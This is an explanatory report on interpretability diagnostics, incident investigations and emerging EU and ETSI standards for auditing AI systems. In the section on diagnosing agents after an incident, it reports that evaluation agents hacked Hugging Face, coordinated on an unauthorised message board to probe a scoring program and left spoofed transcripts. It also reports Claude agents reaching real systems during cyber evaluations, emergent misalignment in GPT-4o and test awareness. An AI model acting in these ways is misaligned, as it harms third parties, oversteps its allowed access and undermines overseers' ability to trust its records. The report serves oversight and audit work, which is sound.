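White-box findings now serve as evidence in documents with a legal role. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the alignment assessment to support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

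But the main change in Anthropic's risk rating that year came from incidents during cyber evaluations, not from a diagnostic. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low when it released Opus 5, and had raised the rating to low by September because the incidents had made it less certain. The models' actions in those incidents evidently affected the rating more than anything Anthropic had read in their activations.

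Outsiders can't repeat the readings without Claude's activations. The institute's tests covered behaviour, and Anthropic chose which internal examples to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for later models.

### Tracing misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o

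OpenAI's researchers asked why a model trained to give bad advice in one narrow area began to misbehave in others. They had full access to GPT-4o, which then generated many of ChatGPT's answers, and to copies they had trained on bad advice.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the original method, which compares a model before and after the harmful training. The researchers first picked out the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They then sampled the model's answers to find which of these affected its behaviour.

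Among the autoencoder's roughly two million features, OpenAI found one in GPT-4o's activations that it called a "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features of this kind became more active after the training and were causally linked to the misbehaviour. It also reports that features related to a helpful assistant became less active and were causally linked to good behaviour.

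Investigating a model takes less effort when it writes out its reasoning for people to read, but GPT-4o does not. Retraining a misaligned copy on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour, so a developer that has already noticed the problem could try retraining without identifying a feature.

The features would be more valuable as an early warning of misbehaviour that no one has yet seen. To rely on them this way, a company would need to know how often they become active in models that behave well, and it would need cases of misbehaviour that arose without deliberate training on bad advice. The work explains how a fault can arise, but so far no decision to release or withdraw a product is known to have depended on it. Outsiders can study similar effects in models with public weights, but they cannot repeat the analysis of GPT-4o without OpenAI's help.

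### Diagnosing agents' behaviour after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Investigators wanted to know what the agents were trying to do and how they had worked together.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning over about two and a half weeks. This kind of diagnosis relies on logs and on what the agents wrote, and does not require a probe or an autoencoder.

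noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a transcript alone was not reliable evidence of what an agent had done. An investigator would need to compare transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as network logs.

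Logs can show what agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but they don't show which part of training led to the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. These would cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

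This is the best outside check among the five cases because the investigators were independent. According to noze, they received no payment. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Other researchers still cannot examine the full logs.

A cheaper alternative is for the developer to search its own records automatically. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how such a search can fail. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and it found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered while gathering material requested by METR, an outside organization. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, so the first search had found at most 75% of the cases.

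Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could search this widely because the software was cheap to run, but Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the software flagged.

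For the fourth incident, Anthropic also examined what an early version of Opus 4.6 wrote during the attack. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model raised the possibility that its target belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model described the target as built for the exercise in 79% of its answers and as a real machine within the exercise in the other 21%. These answers agree with the earlier reasoning but are weaker evidence, because the model gave them after the attack, in response to questions.

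### Which methods reached production

The table compares the five cases, with the status that the published evidence supports.

| Case | Method | Status | Cheaper or simpler alternative | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Probe on autoencoder features | In production | A conventional classifier did as well or better | The method, but not the results on real messages |
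| Anthropic and Google | Probes on the model's own activations | In production at Google; at least in shadow deployment at Anthropic | Separate classifiers, some more accurate but all more expensive to run | Whether the complete system stops harmful requests |
| Claude Opus 5 | Natural language autoencoder | Investigation before release | Reading the transcript revealed one error, but not its possible cause | The model's behaviour, but not the readings |
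| GPT-4o | Autoencoder features | Research | Reading the chain of thought, in models that have one | Similar effects in public models |
| OpenAI agents | Logs and written reasoning | Investigation after an incident | An automated search by the developer | Outsiders did the work, but the full logs remain private |

Every interpretability tool known to have been used on live traffic is a probe that sorts text into a few categories, such as telephone numbers or requests for help with a cyberattack. People can label examples of those categories, so developers can train the probe and count its errors. A probe also adds so little computation that a company can run it on every message. Rakuten's system includes a sparse autoencoder, but only to prepare the input for a classifier with a fixed task.

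A mistake by these probes also has limited consequences. A false alarm removes some harmless words at Rakuten and leads to a second check in Anthropic's system. By contrast, a false reading in a pre-release assessment could delay a sound model or help clear a faulty one.

The natural language autoencoder lacks most of these advantages. It addresses an open-ended question, nobody has the correct answers about what a model was computing, and describing every token in live traffic would take too much computation. OpenAI's features and Anthropic's attribution graphs are also still aids for investigators.

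An investigative tool can still lead to a narrower one that detects a single fault. Suppose the autoencoder's descriptions suggest that a model sometimes treats a deletion of data as approved by the user when it wasn't. People can read the transcripts and label whether the user approved each deletion, and developers can train a probe on those labels. They should compare the probe with an even simpler safeguard, software that blocks every deletion until it finds a recorded approval. If that software works, the company won't need to read activations to prevent the fault, even though the autoencoder helped to find it.

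A regulator can treat commercial use of a diagnostic as evidence that the method is practical, but would still need independent error rates before accepting it in a standard. This is because a company may adopt a probe that misses many cases if the probe is cheap and other safeguards catch some of those cases.

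## Making results reproducible and reporting them as evidence

A regulator can rely on an auditor's result only if a second competent auditor would reach the same conclusion. Suppose two auditors examine a bank's credit-scoring model with the same software. If one reports that arrears cause most refusals and the other blames low income, the regulator can't use either report until it knows why they differ.

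Two auditors can usually agree about a monitor such as the retailer's probe, because they run it on the same labelled messages at the same threshold and count the same mistakes. An auditor who wants to explain a model's internal computation must make many more decisions, such as which prompts to use, how to switch off a component and how large an effect must be to count. If a colleague reruns her code on her data, he repeats all those decisions, so he checks her calculations but not the decisions themselves. The regulator also needs to know whether an auditor who made different but reasonable decisions would have reached the same conclusion.

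### Two explanations of one small network

Researchers have disagreed about how even a very simple network works. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour differently, and a third that found both partly right.

The network's task was to combine two reorderings of a short list. For example, if the first turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4 and the second reverses the list, the result is 4 1 2 3. A list of five items has 120 possible reorderings, which makes 14,400 pairs, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one.

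Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup but concluded that each neuron sorts the reorderings into sets, such as all those that put item 5 first. In their account, the network can combine enough of these sets to rule out every answer except one.

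Much of the evidence fitted both accounts. The network's outputs correlated with a quantity that matrix multiplication would produce, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting the sets two reorderings share can produce the same correlation. They found no sign of matrix multiplication itself, except in one very simple form. They also tested their own account by altering the network. For instance, when they swapped the parts that handle the left and right inputs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 1%, as they had expected.

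In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Each team had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Wu and colleagues also repeated the alterations on a network that could not work the way Stander and colleagues described, and the results still seemed to support that explanation. So although the alterations could have refuted the explanation, the original results were only weak evidence for it.

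Wu and colleagues used a stricter test for their own explanation. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every pair. The guarantee weakens as the network departs from the explanation. With their explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not obtain a useful guarantee for any network. They acknowledge that a poor guarantee does not prove an explanation wrong, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks.

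Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods. Both teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, so they seem to have differed mainly in what they measured and accepted as proof. Auditors of a commercial language model would face a harder problem, because they can't try every input and have no complete mathematical description of the task.

### One task under thousands of settings

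Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an explanation of a language model depends on the analyst's choices. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, here "Anna". Software searched the model's 32,491 internal connections for a circuit that performs this task. The search requires the analyst to make seven choices, and Mahale took all the options for them from published software.

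The last column of the table gives the share of result pairs that would still disagree if every analyst made that one choice the same way. With no choice fixed, 73.2% of pairs disagreed.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | What to put in place of a connection that is switched off | 7 | 70.1% |
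| Discovery objective | How to score the importance of each connection | 7, of which 1 failed to run | 70.2% |
| Threshold | Which cut-off determines the size of the circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | Which kind of altered prompt to compare with | 4, for five of the ablations | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which form of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | Which sample of prompts to draw | 5 | 73.1% |

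Mahale preregistered the study by recording the analysis plan before the main run. Under the plan, the evidence would count as unstable if more than 20% of pairs disagreed. The plan covered 18,480 combinations of settings, called specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim about the model.

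A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file under Annex IV, the AI Act's list of required technical documentation. Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because it could have described the same circuit in different ways. Each statement gave the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and whether few, some or many components took part, so there were nine possible statements.

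The most common statement, made in 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour depends on many components and mainly on early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components and mainly on late layers. A regulator who received both statements would not know whether to examine the early or the late layers.

The circuits themselves also had little in common, with the median pair sharing only 4% of the connections found in either circuit. Different circuits could still carry out the same computation, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

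### Why fixing one setting is not enough

The table suggests that a standard prescribing only one of the settings would achieve little. Fixing the evaluation metric, which made the most difference, still left disagreement at almost three times the limit.

A standards body might also specify the wrong setting. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, so a body that looked only at the circuits would probably specify those two settings first. The metric accounted for less than 1% of that variation, but it had the largest effect on the statements a regulator would read.

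Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced disagreement to 27.5%, a larger reduction than from fixing any of the seven choices. When Mahale also removed any mention of size from the statements, so that they named only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

Very large circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, did all lead to a single statement. But random selections of that many connections also all led to a single statement, because they include some part of every component. Agreement is weak evidence if an auditor could get it by picking connections at random.

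### The filability criterion

Mahale proposes a rule, the filability criterion, for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file:

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

The tolerance is the share of results that the regulator allows to differ from the most common one. Suppose ten auditors examine the same model with different but defensible settings, and eight produce the same statement. That statement has a share of 0.8, so it just passes with a tolerance of 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, it fails because nine auditors would have to agree. In the GPT-2 study, the share was 0.411, which fails at either tolerance.

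When eight of ten auditors agree, a share of 0.8, the ten statements can still differ in 38% of pairs. Ten auditors form 45 pairs, and the eight who agree account for 28 of them. If the other two disagree with everyone, including each other, the statements in the remaining 17 pairs differ. A regulator should therefore ask for both the share of auditors who agree and the share of pairs that differ.

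Mahale also produced simpler statements for people affected by a decision, naming the part of the input that mattered most, but these did not solve the problem. Even when only two answers were possible, the more common one made up just 72.9% of answers.

The criterion spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct. The provider lists the defensible settings, cites a source for each, publishes the program that produces the statements, and calculates the share.

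A provider could exploit this freedom by listing only settings whose results agree, or by choosing a statement so vague that every circuit fits it. An independent body could prevent this by fixing the list of settings and the form of the statement in advance. The criterion also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if all ten auditors use the same faulty tool, they may agree on a wrong result.

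The regulator would also have to decide how to treat settings that produce no circuit. Mahale left them out of the calculation. If they were counted as a separate result, only about 20% of the 15,840 specifications would produce the most common statement. Counting them separately seems better for an audit, since a competent auditor might report that "we found no circuit that explains this behaviour".

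### Limits of the GPT-2 study

Mahale is the study's only author, and the results cover one task on one small, old model. Mahale had registered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. Larger models have more components, and nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the disagreement.

The 73.2% is also not the probability that two real auditors would disagree, because it weights every specification equally and experienced auditors would probably prefer some settings to others. One evaluation metric accepted nearly every circuit while the other three rejected between 63% and 78%, so that metric accounted for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

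The circuits did carry some information. At equal size, statements based on them disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random selections of connections. If Mahale had ignored size, the random selections would have appeared more consistent than the real circuits, because the large random selections all led to the same statement. A comparison with random results can therefore mislead unless the things compared match in other respects.

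The study's findings concern circuits, and mainly affect providers that want to use a circuit to document how a system works. They give no reason to distrust a black-box test that counts how often changing an input changes the decision.

### Reports that misuse their evidence

Even if two auditors agree on the facts, a report may cite evidence that doesn't support its conclusion. Yoo's experiment on policy audits, discussed earlier, had ten evidence conditions. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote one report on each of 60 policy passages under each condition, 600 in all. Only the evidence changed, for example from highlighted text to readings from inside a second small model, Gemma 2 2B.

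The auditor cited an average of 10.13 items per report when it received internal evidence, compared with 3.87 when it received highlighted text, but it tied its claims less closely to the passage. A regulator who judged thoroughness by counting citations would therefore have preferred the weaker reports.

The auditor relied most on the evidence that was easiest to read. It cited 93% of the available labels for autoencoder features, which named broad themes such as transparency and accountability, but only 3% of the steering results. When Yoo secretly supplied evidence from another case, the auditor cited 96% of the labels. One of these reports concerned a passage that set out duties of confidentiality and a right to complain. The auditor correctly identified the confidentiality duty, but supported it with the other case's evidence about transparency.

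In a separate check, Yoo used activation patching to find where Gemma's answers to simple policy questions came from. For questions about how binding a rule is, two layers had a clear effect at the last token of the prompt. No layer had a clear effect when the same questions came in a different prompt format. In the original format, no layer had a clear effect for questions about who holds authority either. The broad labels in the reports therefore suggested much more about Gemma's reasoning than the patching could confirm.

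#### Combining text with internal evidence

A hybrid package combined the highlighted text with the internal evidence. Reviewers scored its reports at 4.92 for usefulness, compared with 4.68 for text alone, and the reports were almost as well tied to the passage. The hybrid scored higher on usefulness in 17 cases, lower in 3 and the same in 40. But misuse of evidence increased in every case, rising from 1.00 to 2.13 overall.

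It is also unclear why the hybrid helped. It contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 in the text package, so the auditor may have benefited simply from more material. Yoo suggests testing a hybrid package with a limited number of items.

The hybrid did not prevent legal errors. One passage from the AI Act explains when a system on the Annex III list does not count as high-risk. The auditor wrongly described such systems as "low risk". A system outside the high-risk rules can still be subject to other duties under the Act.

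#### What the experiment can't settle

Both models were small, and the auditor was an AI. A human auditor might notice irrelevant evidence more often, but Yoo did not test this. Someone looking for a hidden backdoor would have no policy text to consult. Internal evidence might therefore be more useful to her, but she would have more trouble noticing when it was wrong.

The scores also vary in reliability. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers agreed strongly about misuse of evidence but only weakly about correctness. The finding that auditors misused internal evidence is therefore more reliable than the small differences found in correctness.

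A report form can make misuse easier to detect. On Yoo's form, the auditor separates the source text, the evidence and their own claims, and links each finding to specific items. The auditor also lists other plausible readings and the internal evidence that actually influenced the report. The second reviewer can then check each link instead of judging whether the conclusion sounds right.

### Common mistakes and how to check for them

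In a proposal for how interpretability researchers should set guidelines, Lan and colleagues list common mistakes and a check for each. The table gives the mistakes and checks most relevant to an audit.

| Mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the chosen examples but fails on others | Test it on altered inputs and on data kept aside |
| The researcher shows only favourable cases | Use random samples or the full data, and report failures |
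| The method also "works" on a model that has learned nothing | Repeat it with random weights or scrambled labels; the result should get worse |
| The researcher mistakes a correlation for a cause | Change or remove the component and measure the effect |
| Several explanations fit the same evidence | Test the alternatives and state the uncertainty |
| Automatic labels make meaningless features look convincing | Test whether the features affect the output, and compare with a random model |
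| Features change from one training run to the next | Train several times and report which features return |
| Another part of the model takes over when one part is removed | Remove different combinations of components |
| The result depends on the wording of the prompts | Repeat the test with several templates and datasets |
| The researcher describes the model in human terms without evidence | Describe what the component does and what changes when it is altered |

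A study can pass these checks and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as a definitive checklist, because they may omit the test that would expose a study's fault.

An invented medical study illustrates an audit. A model reads short descriptions of patients and marks possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check that the altered prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main results on new prompts. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

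Suppose that activating one component raises the probability of "urgent" from 30% to 40%, but also raises "not urgent" from 30% to 40%, because unrelated words become less likely. The two answers are still equally likely. In the invented audit, the auditors compare the two answers directly and find that several supposedly important components have no effect on the choice between them or push the model towards "not urgent". They therefore reject the study's main claim, even though they could reproduce its results.

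### What a diagnostic report should contain

A second auditor should be able to repeat the test from the report, and a regulator should be able to see how far the conclusion extends. The table uses invented figures to show how a report on the retailer's probe could meet both requirements.

| Part of the report | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The measurable question and the acceptance rule | Does the probe miss at most 10 items of personal data in 1,000, with at most 20 false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages? |
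| Settings fixed in advance | A dated plan with the versions, data, threshold and scoring rule | Threshold of 0.20; an item counts as found only if the probe marks all of it |
| Main result | Error rates, sample sizes and uncertainty | 9 misses and 16 false alarms per 1,000, with the range for each |
| Alternative settings | Results for other choices that an auditor could defend | At a threshold of 0.50, the probe misses 31 items per 1,000 and fails |
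| Null control | The same procedure where it should find nothing | A probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing |
| Failures | Missing results, crashed tests and the worst errors | The software could not read 12 messages; most misses were addresses |
| Limits of the claim | Where the conclusion does not apply | Outgoing messages, other languages and later versions of the probe |

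Fixing the settings in advance stops the auditor from choosing a threshold after seeing which one passes. Sometimes she will have good reason to depart from the plan, such as a damaged file. Mahale kept a dated record of every such change and noted whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. A regulator could require the same record.

The settings to vary depend on the claim. For the probe, the auditor could vary the threshold, the scoring rule and the source of the messages. If she claims that a circuit explains a behaviour, she should also vary the metric and the way she switches off components, and report both the share of settings that produce the most common statement and the share of pairs of settings whose statements disagree. She should include settings that produced no result. Testing every combination multiplies the computing required, which a provider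 could object to, so for a minor claim the auditor could test a random sample.

The null control should resemble the real test as closely as possible. For a circuit, the control is a random selection of the same number of connections. The auditor can also run her test on a model for which she knows the explanation is false, as Wu and colleagues did. If the explanation still passes, she needs a more demanding test.

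Failures belong in the main report because they can change how a regulator reads the result. A reader of the GPT-2 study who didn't know that 8,279 specifications yielded no circuit could assume that the method always finds one. Lan and colleagues also want researchers to report settings, data and code in a structured format, so that another auditor can recalculate the results. If a developer withholds some of this material as confidential, the auditor should say what is missing and which results nobody else can check.

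The auditor should word her conclusion as narrowly as the test requires. For example, she could write, "This version of the probe met the acceptance rule on Japanese customer messages collected in May," which a second auditor can check. The test would not support the much broader claim that "the retailer's system protects personal data."

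## Writing the standard and putting it into force

An auditor's narrow conclusion about one version of a probe helps a regulator only if someone has decided how well the probe must perform and what the auditor must report. When a law leaves those decisions to a technical standard, the standard's drafters can specify the method, the required result or the contents of the report.

### Three kinds of standard

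A method standard prescribes the procedure. For the retailer's probe, it might require training a linear probe on layer 12 with a specified set of 10,000 messages and flagging every token that scores above 0.20. Two auditors who follow the standard should get the same result, and a small company does not need an expert to choose a method. Some safety-critical industries already use such rules. Lan and colleagues mention High Integrity C++, guidelines for writing reliable software for cars and aircraft.

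A committee that prescribes a procedure has to know which one works best. A standard that required a probe to detect personal data would have excluded the conventional classifier that did as well or better in Rakuten's tests. The GPT-2 study suggests that prescribing any single setting for circuit analysis would achieve little.

A performance standard specifies the required result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require that a tool miss at most 10 of every 1,000 items of personal data. A company could meet it with a probe, a classifier or a method not yet invented. To write such a standard, the committee has to choose the required level of performance and needs test cases with known answers. People can create these cases for personal data but not for natural backdoors in whole models.

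Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, suggests as a general rule that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task. If a commonly used tool without AI does better than people, the system should match the tool. Other AI systems would count as a benchmark only once they have proved accurate over a reasonable period. A provider that met the rule could gain a presumption of conformity.

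Suppose employees who remove personal data by hand miss 15 items in 1,000, and a simple search for number patterns misses 40. The standard would then allow the probe to miss at most 15. That limit depends on which employees the committee tests, because tired employees miss more than fresh ones. Where nobody can measure accuracy, Schnurr would ask case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid putting its users at risk. That question gives an auditor little help in judging an explanation of a model's internals. The think tank CERRE published the proposal with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft, though the members are not responsible for its contents.

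A reporting standard only requires a company to disclose information such as the error rates, the sample size, the source of the messages and any failed tests. It can work before experts agree on a method or an acceptable level of performance, and the reports supply evidence for a later performance standard. But a company could still comply if it honestly reported that its probe misses half of all personal data.

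A committee can combine performance levels, reporting duties and prescribed methods. While the science is unsettled, the committee can justify a performance level for monitors whose errors people can count, and a duty to report explanations of a model's internals. It can also prescribe a method for the parts of a test that do not depend on the diagnostic, such as how to draw the sample.

### Precedents in biology and medicine

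Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Laboratories processed the data in different ways, and outsiders often could not interpret or compare the results. In 2001 researchers published MIAME, short for "minimum information about a microarray experiment". Scientists who follow it can choose their own chip and analysis, but they supply their raw and processed data, describe the samples and the design, and explain how they processed the measurements.

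MIAME had no legal force, but many journals required it for publication. A regulator or a large customer could do the same for diagnostics by refusing reports that omit the model version, the prompts or the settings. But a complete report can still describe a poor experiment, so readers also need a way to judge the evidence.

In medicine, the writers of treatment guidelines use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five kinds of weakness, which the table adapts to diagnostics.

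| Weakness | Example in medicine | Equivalent for a diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew which patients received the drug | The developer chose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Inconsistency | Trials contradict each other | Different settings lead to different circuits |
| Indirectness | The trial covered a different group of patients | Auditors tested the tool only on planted faults |
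| Imprecision | Too few patients took part | The auditing game had only five models |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable trials remained unpublished | The vendor reported only the datasets on which its tool did better |

On such a scale, the evidence that diagnostics can detect sandbagging would probably rate as low or very low. A regulator could then match the consequence of an alarm to the diagnostic's rating. An alarm from a low-rated diagnostic might lead to further investigation, while only an alarm from a high-rated one could keep a product off the market. Reviewers can still rate the same evidence differently, so they would have to publish their reasons.

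### Who is writing the standards

In the EU, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, writes the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. This harmonised standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, meaning the procedures a provider uses to plan, record and correct its work. It could help ensure that a provider runs its diagnostics on schedule, but it is unlikely to settle how accurate an explanation must be. JTC 21's work on transparency and human oversight is a better place to set that requirement.

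The committee has known for some time that measurement is difficult. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a 2024 CEN-CENELEC technical report, lists measurement and metrics among the technical challenges. The public also sees little of how committees resolve such questions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the drafting more transparent in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

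ISO/IEC's specification on explainability gives committees a shared vocabulary and a range of approaches, but it sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC is also working on a series of documents about testing AI systems. In July 2025, the US agency NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST offers zero drafts to standards organisations as a starting point, so an outline for one is several stages away from a finished standard.

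ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third standards organisation that the EU officially recognises. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI's EN 304 223, which contains 13 principles for protecting AI systems against attacks such as data poisoning. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) covers repeated checks on a system in use.

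| Body | Document | Stage reached | Use for diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | EN 18286:2026, quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Procedures for planning and recording tests |
| ISO/IEC | Specification on explainability | Published September 2025; voluntary | Shared terms and approaches |
| NIST | Zero draft on testing and evaluation | Outline published July 2025 | A possible basis for later standards |
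| ETSI | EN 304 223, security | Published European Standard | Protection of the system under test |
| ETSI | TS 104 008, continuous auditing | Published January 2026; voluntary | A cycle for repeating a test in use |

### How ETSI's continuous audit works

A conventional audit describes a system at one moment, and the provider may retrain the model a week later. In its announcement of TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) presents continuous auditing as a way to support the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The cycle works as follows:

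1. **Scope.** The provider gathers the requirements that apply to the system in one document. If they conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy.
2. **Measurements and thresholds.** The provider identifies the risks and turns each requirement into a metric with a threshold, a method and a frequency. It must justify the threshold. Software can read the resulting file and use it to run the tests. Stakeholders approve the file at the start and again after significant changes.
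3. **Trigger.** A date in the calendar or a system update can start an assessment. So can an event such as a drop in performance, a security anomaly or data drift, which means that current data no longer resemble the training data.
4. **Evidence.** Software collects material such as logs, outputs or model weights and calculates the metrics.
5. **Comparison.** The software compares each result with its threshold and records any failure.
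6. **Report and status.** A report links every result to its requirement and evidence. The system keeps its conformity status if the results meet the thresholds. Otherwise, the responsible party changes or revokes the status.
7. **Follow-up.** The provider corrects the fault, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

The provider can assess itself or give an outside body access to the results. A certification body could receive new results continuously and renew or revoke a certificate in response. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that such a certificate would depend on current data rather than fixed review dates.

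#### The personal-data example

In an annex, ETSI applies the cycle to a fictional company whose AI assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies. Software scans the assistant's outputs and logs for personal data every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. It uses a language model trained to find names, and pattern matching to find email addresses and telephone numbers. The leak rate is the share of outputs and log entries in which the scanner detects personal data. The limit is 0.5%, and the rate in the sample report is 0.3%, so the system passes.

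This test would complement Rakuten's probe, which examines incoming messages. But the leak rate counts only the leaks the scanner detects. If the scanner raised no false alarms but found only half the leaks, the true rate would be 0.6% and the system should have failed. A company could therefore improve its result by using a scanner that misses more leaks. The specification requires providers to document the uncertainty of their measurements, including any that comes from AI in the testing tool, but the sample report gives no error rates for the scanner.

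The company also chooses the threshold. Its engineers consider zero impractical because scanners raise false alarms. With a million outputs and log entries, a threshold of 0.5% would permit 5,000 detected leaks. An outside assessor can question that threshold, but in a self-assessment the company reviews its own results.

In a second example, a system that forecasts demand for a retailer exceeds its limit for data drift, and its status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)". The company then has eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the data. Nothing in the example requires the company to stop using the system in the meantime, so a regulator that wants a stricter consequence would have to add one.

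The cycle could include a white-box diagnostic, because ETSI's list of evidence includes model weights and intermediate processing data. The cycle suits a probe, which software can run and score automatically, much better than an investigation in which a person must interpret a circuit. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to do so.

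### A specimen clause for the personal-data probe

The following invented clause turns the retailer's acceptance rule into a performance standard with a few prescribed methods. "Operator" means the company that uses the tool, here the retailer.

1. **Scope.** This clause applies to tools that detect names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in customers' messages before an AI system processes them. The operator may use a probe or any other tool that passes the test.
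2. **Test set.** An independent tester draws messages at random from the past three months of real traffic until the sample contains 3,000 items of personal data, each from a different customer, and 3,000 harmless messages. Two people label each message without seeing the tool's output. The tool's developers do not see the messages.
3. **Minimum performance.** The result must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 99%, and with the same confidence that specificity is at least 98%. The tool therefore passes if it misses at most 20 items and raises at most 47 false alarms. It finds an item only if it marks all of it.
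4. **Controls.** The tester runs the same test on a conventional text classifier and on a copy of the tool trained with shuffled labels. The report includes both results. If the copy does better than chance, the test is invalid.
5. **Retests.** The tester repeats the test every six months, before the operator deploys a new version of the tool or of the model it reads, and before the operator serves customers in a new language. The tester also repeats it within 14 days if the share of flagged messages rises or falls by a quarter.
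6. **Failure.** The operator stops relying on the tool, protects the data by another approved means and informs the regulator within seven days. After two consecutive failures, it suspends the AI system until a tool passes. Each retest uses new messages.

#### The choices that people could contest

The scope covers only four types of data, and only in incoming messages. A broader definition would be closer to the legal duty, but the two people labelling the messages would disagree more often. The operator would also need a separate test for the AI system's replies, perhaps a corrected version of ETSI's leak rate.

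Real messages make the test more relevant, but strangers then have to read customers' personal data. Artificial messages avoid this, but a probe that works only on artificial messages could then be approved. Random sampling can also hide poor results for small groups. If only 10 of the 3,000 items came from messages in Portuguese, the probe could miss all of them and still pass. Requiring a minimum score for each language would prevent this, but each language would then need a large sample.

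The required percentages are policy choices, and requiring 95% confidence makes them stricter than they look. A probe that misses 9 items in 1,000 meets the retailer's original limit, but it would miss about 27 in a sample of 3,000 and usually fail this clause. The committee could accept the measured rate without a margin for chance, but more inadequate probes would then pass.

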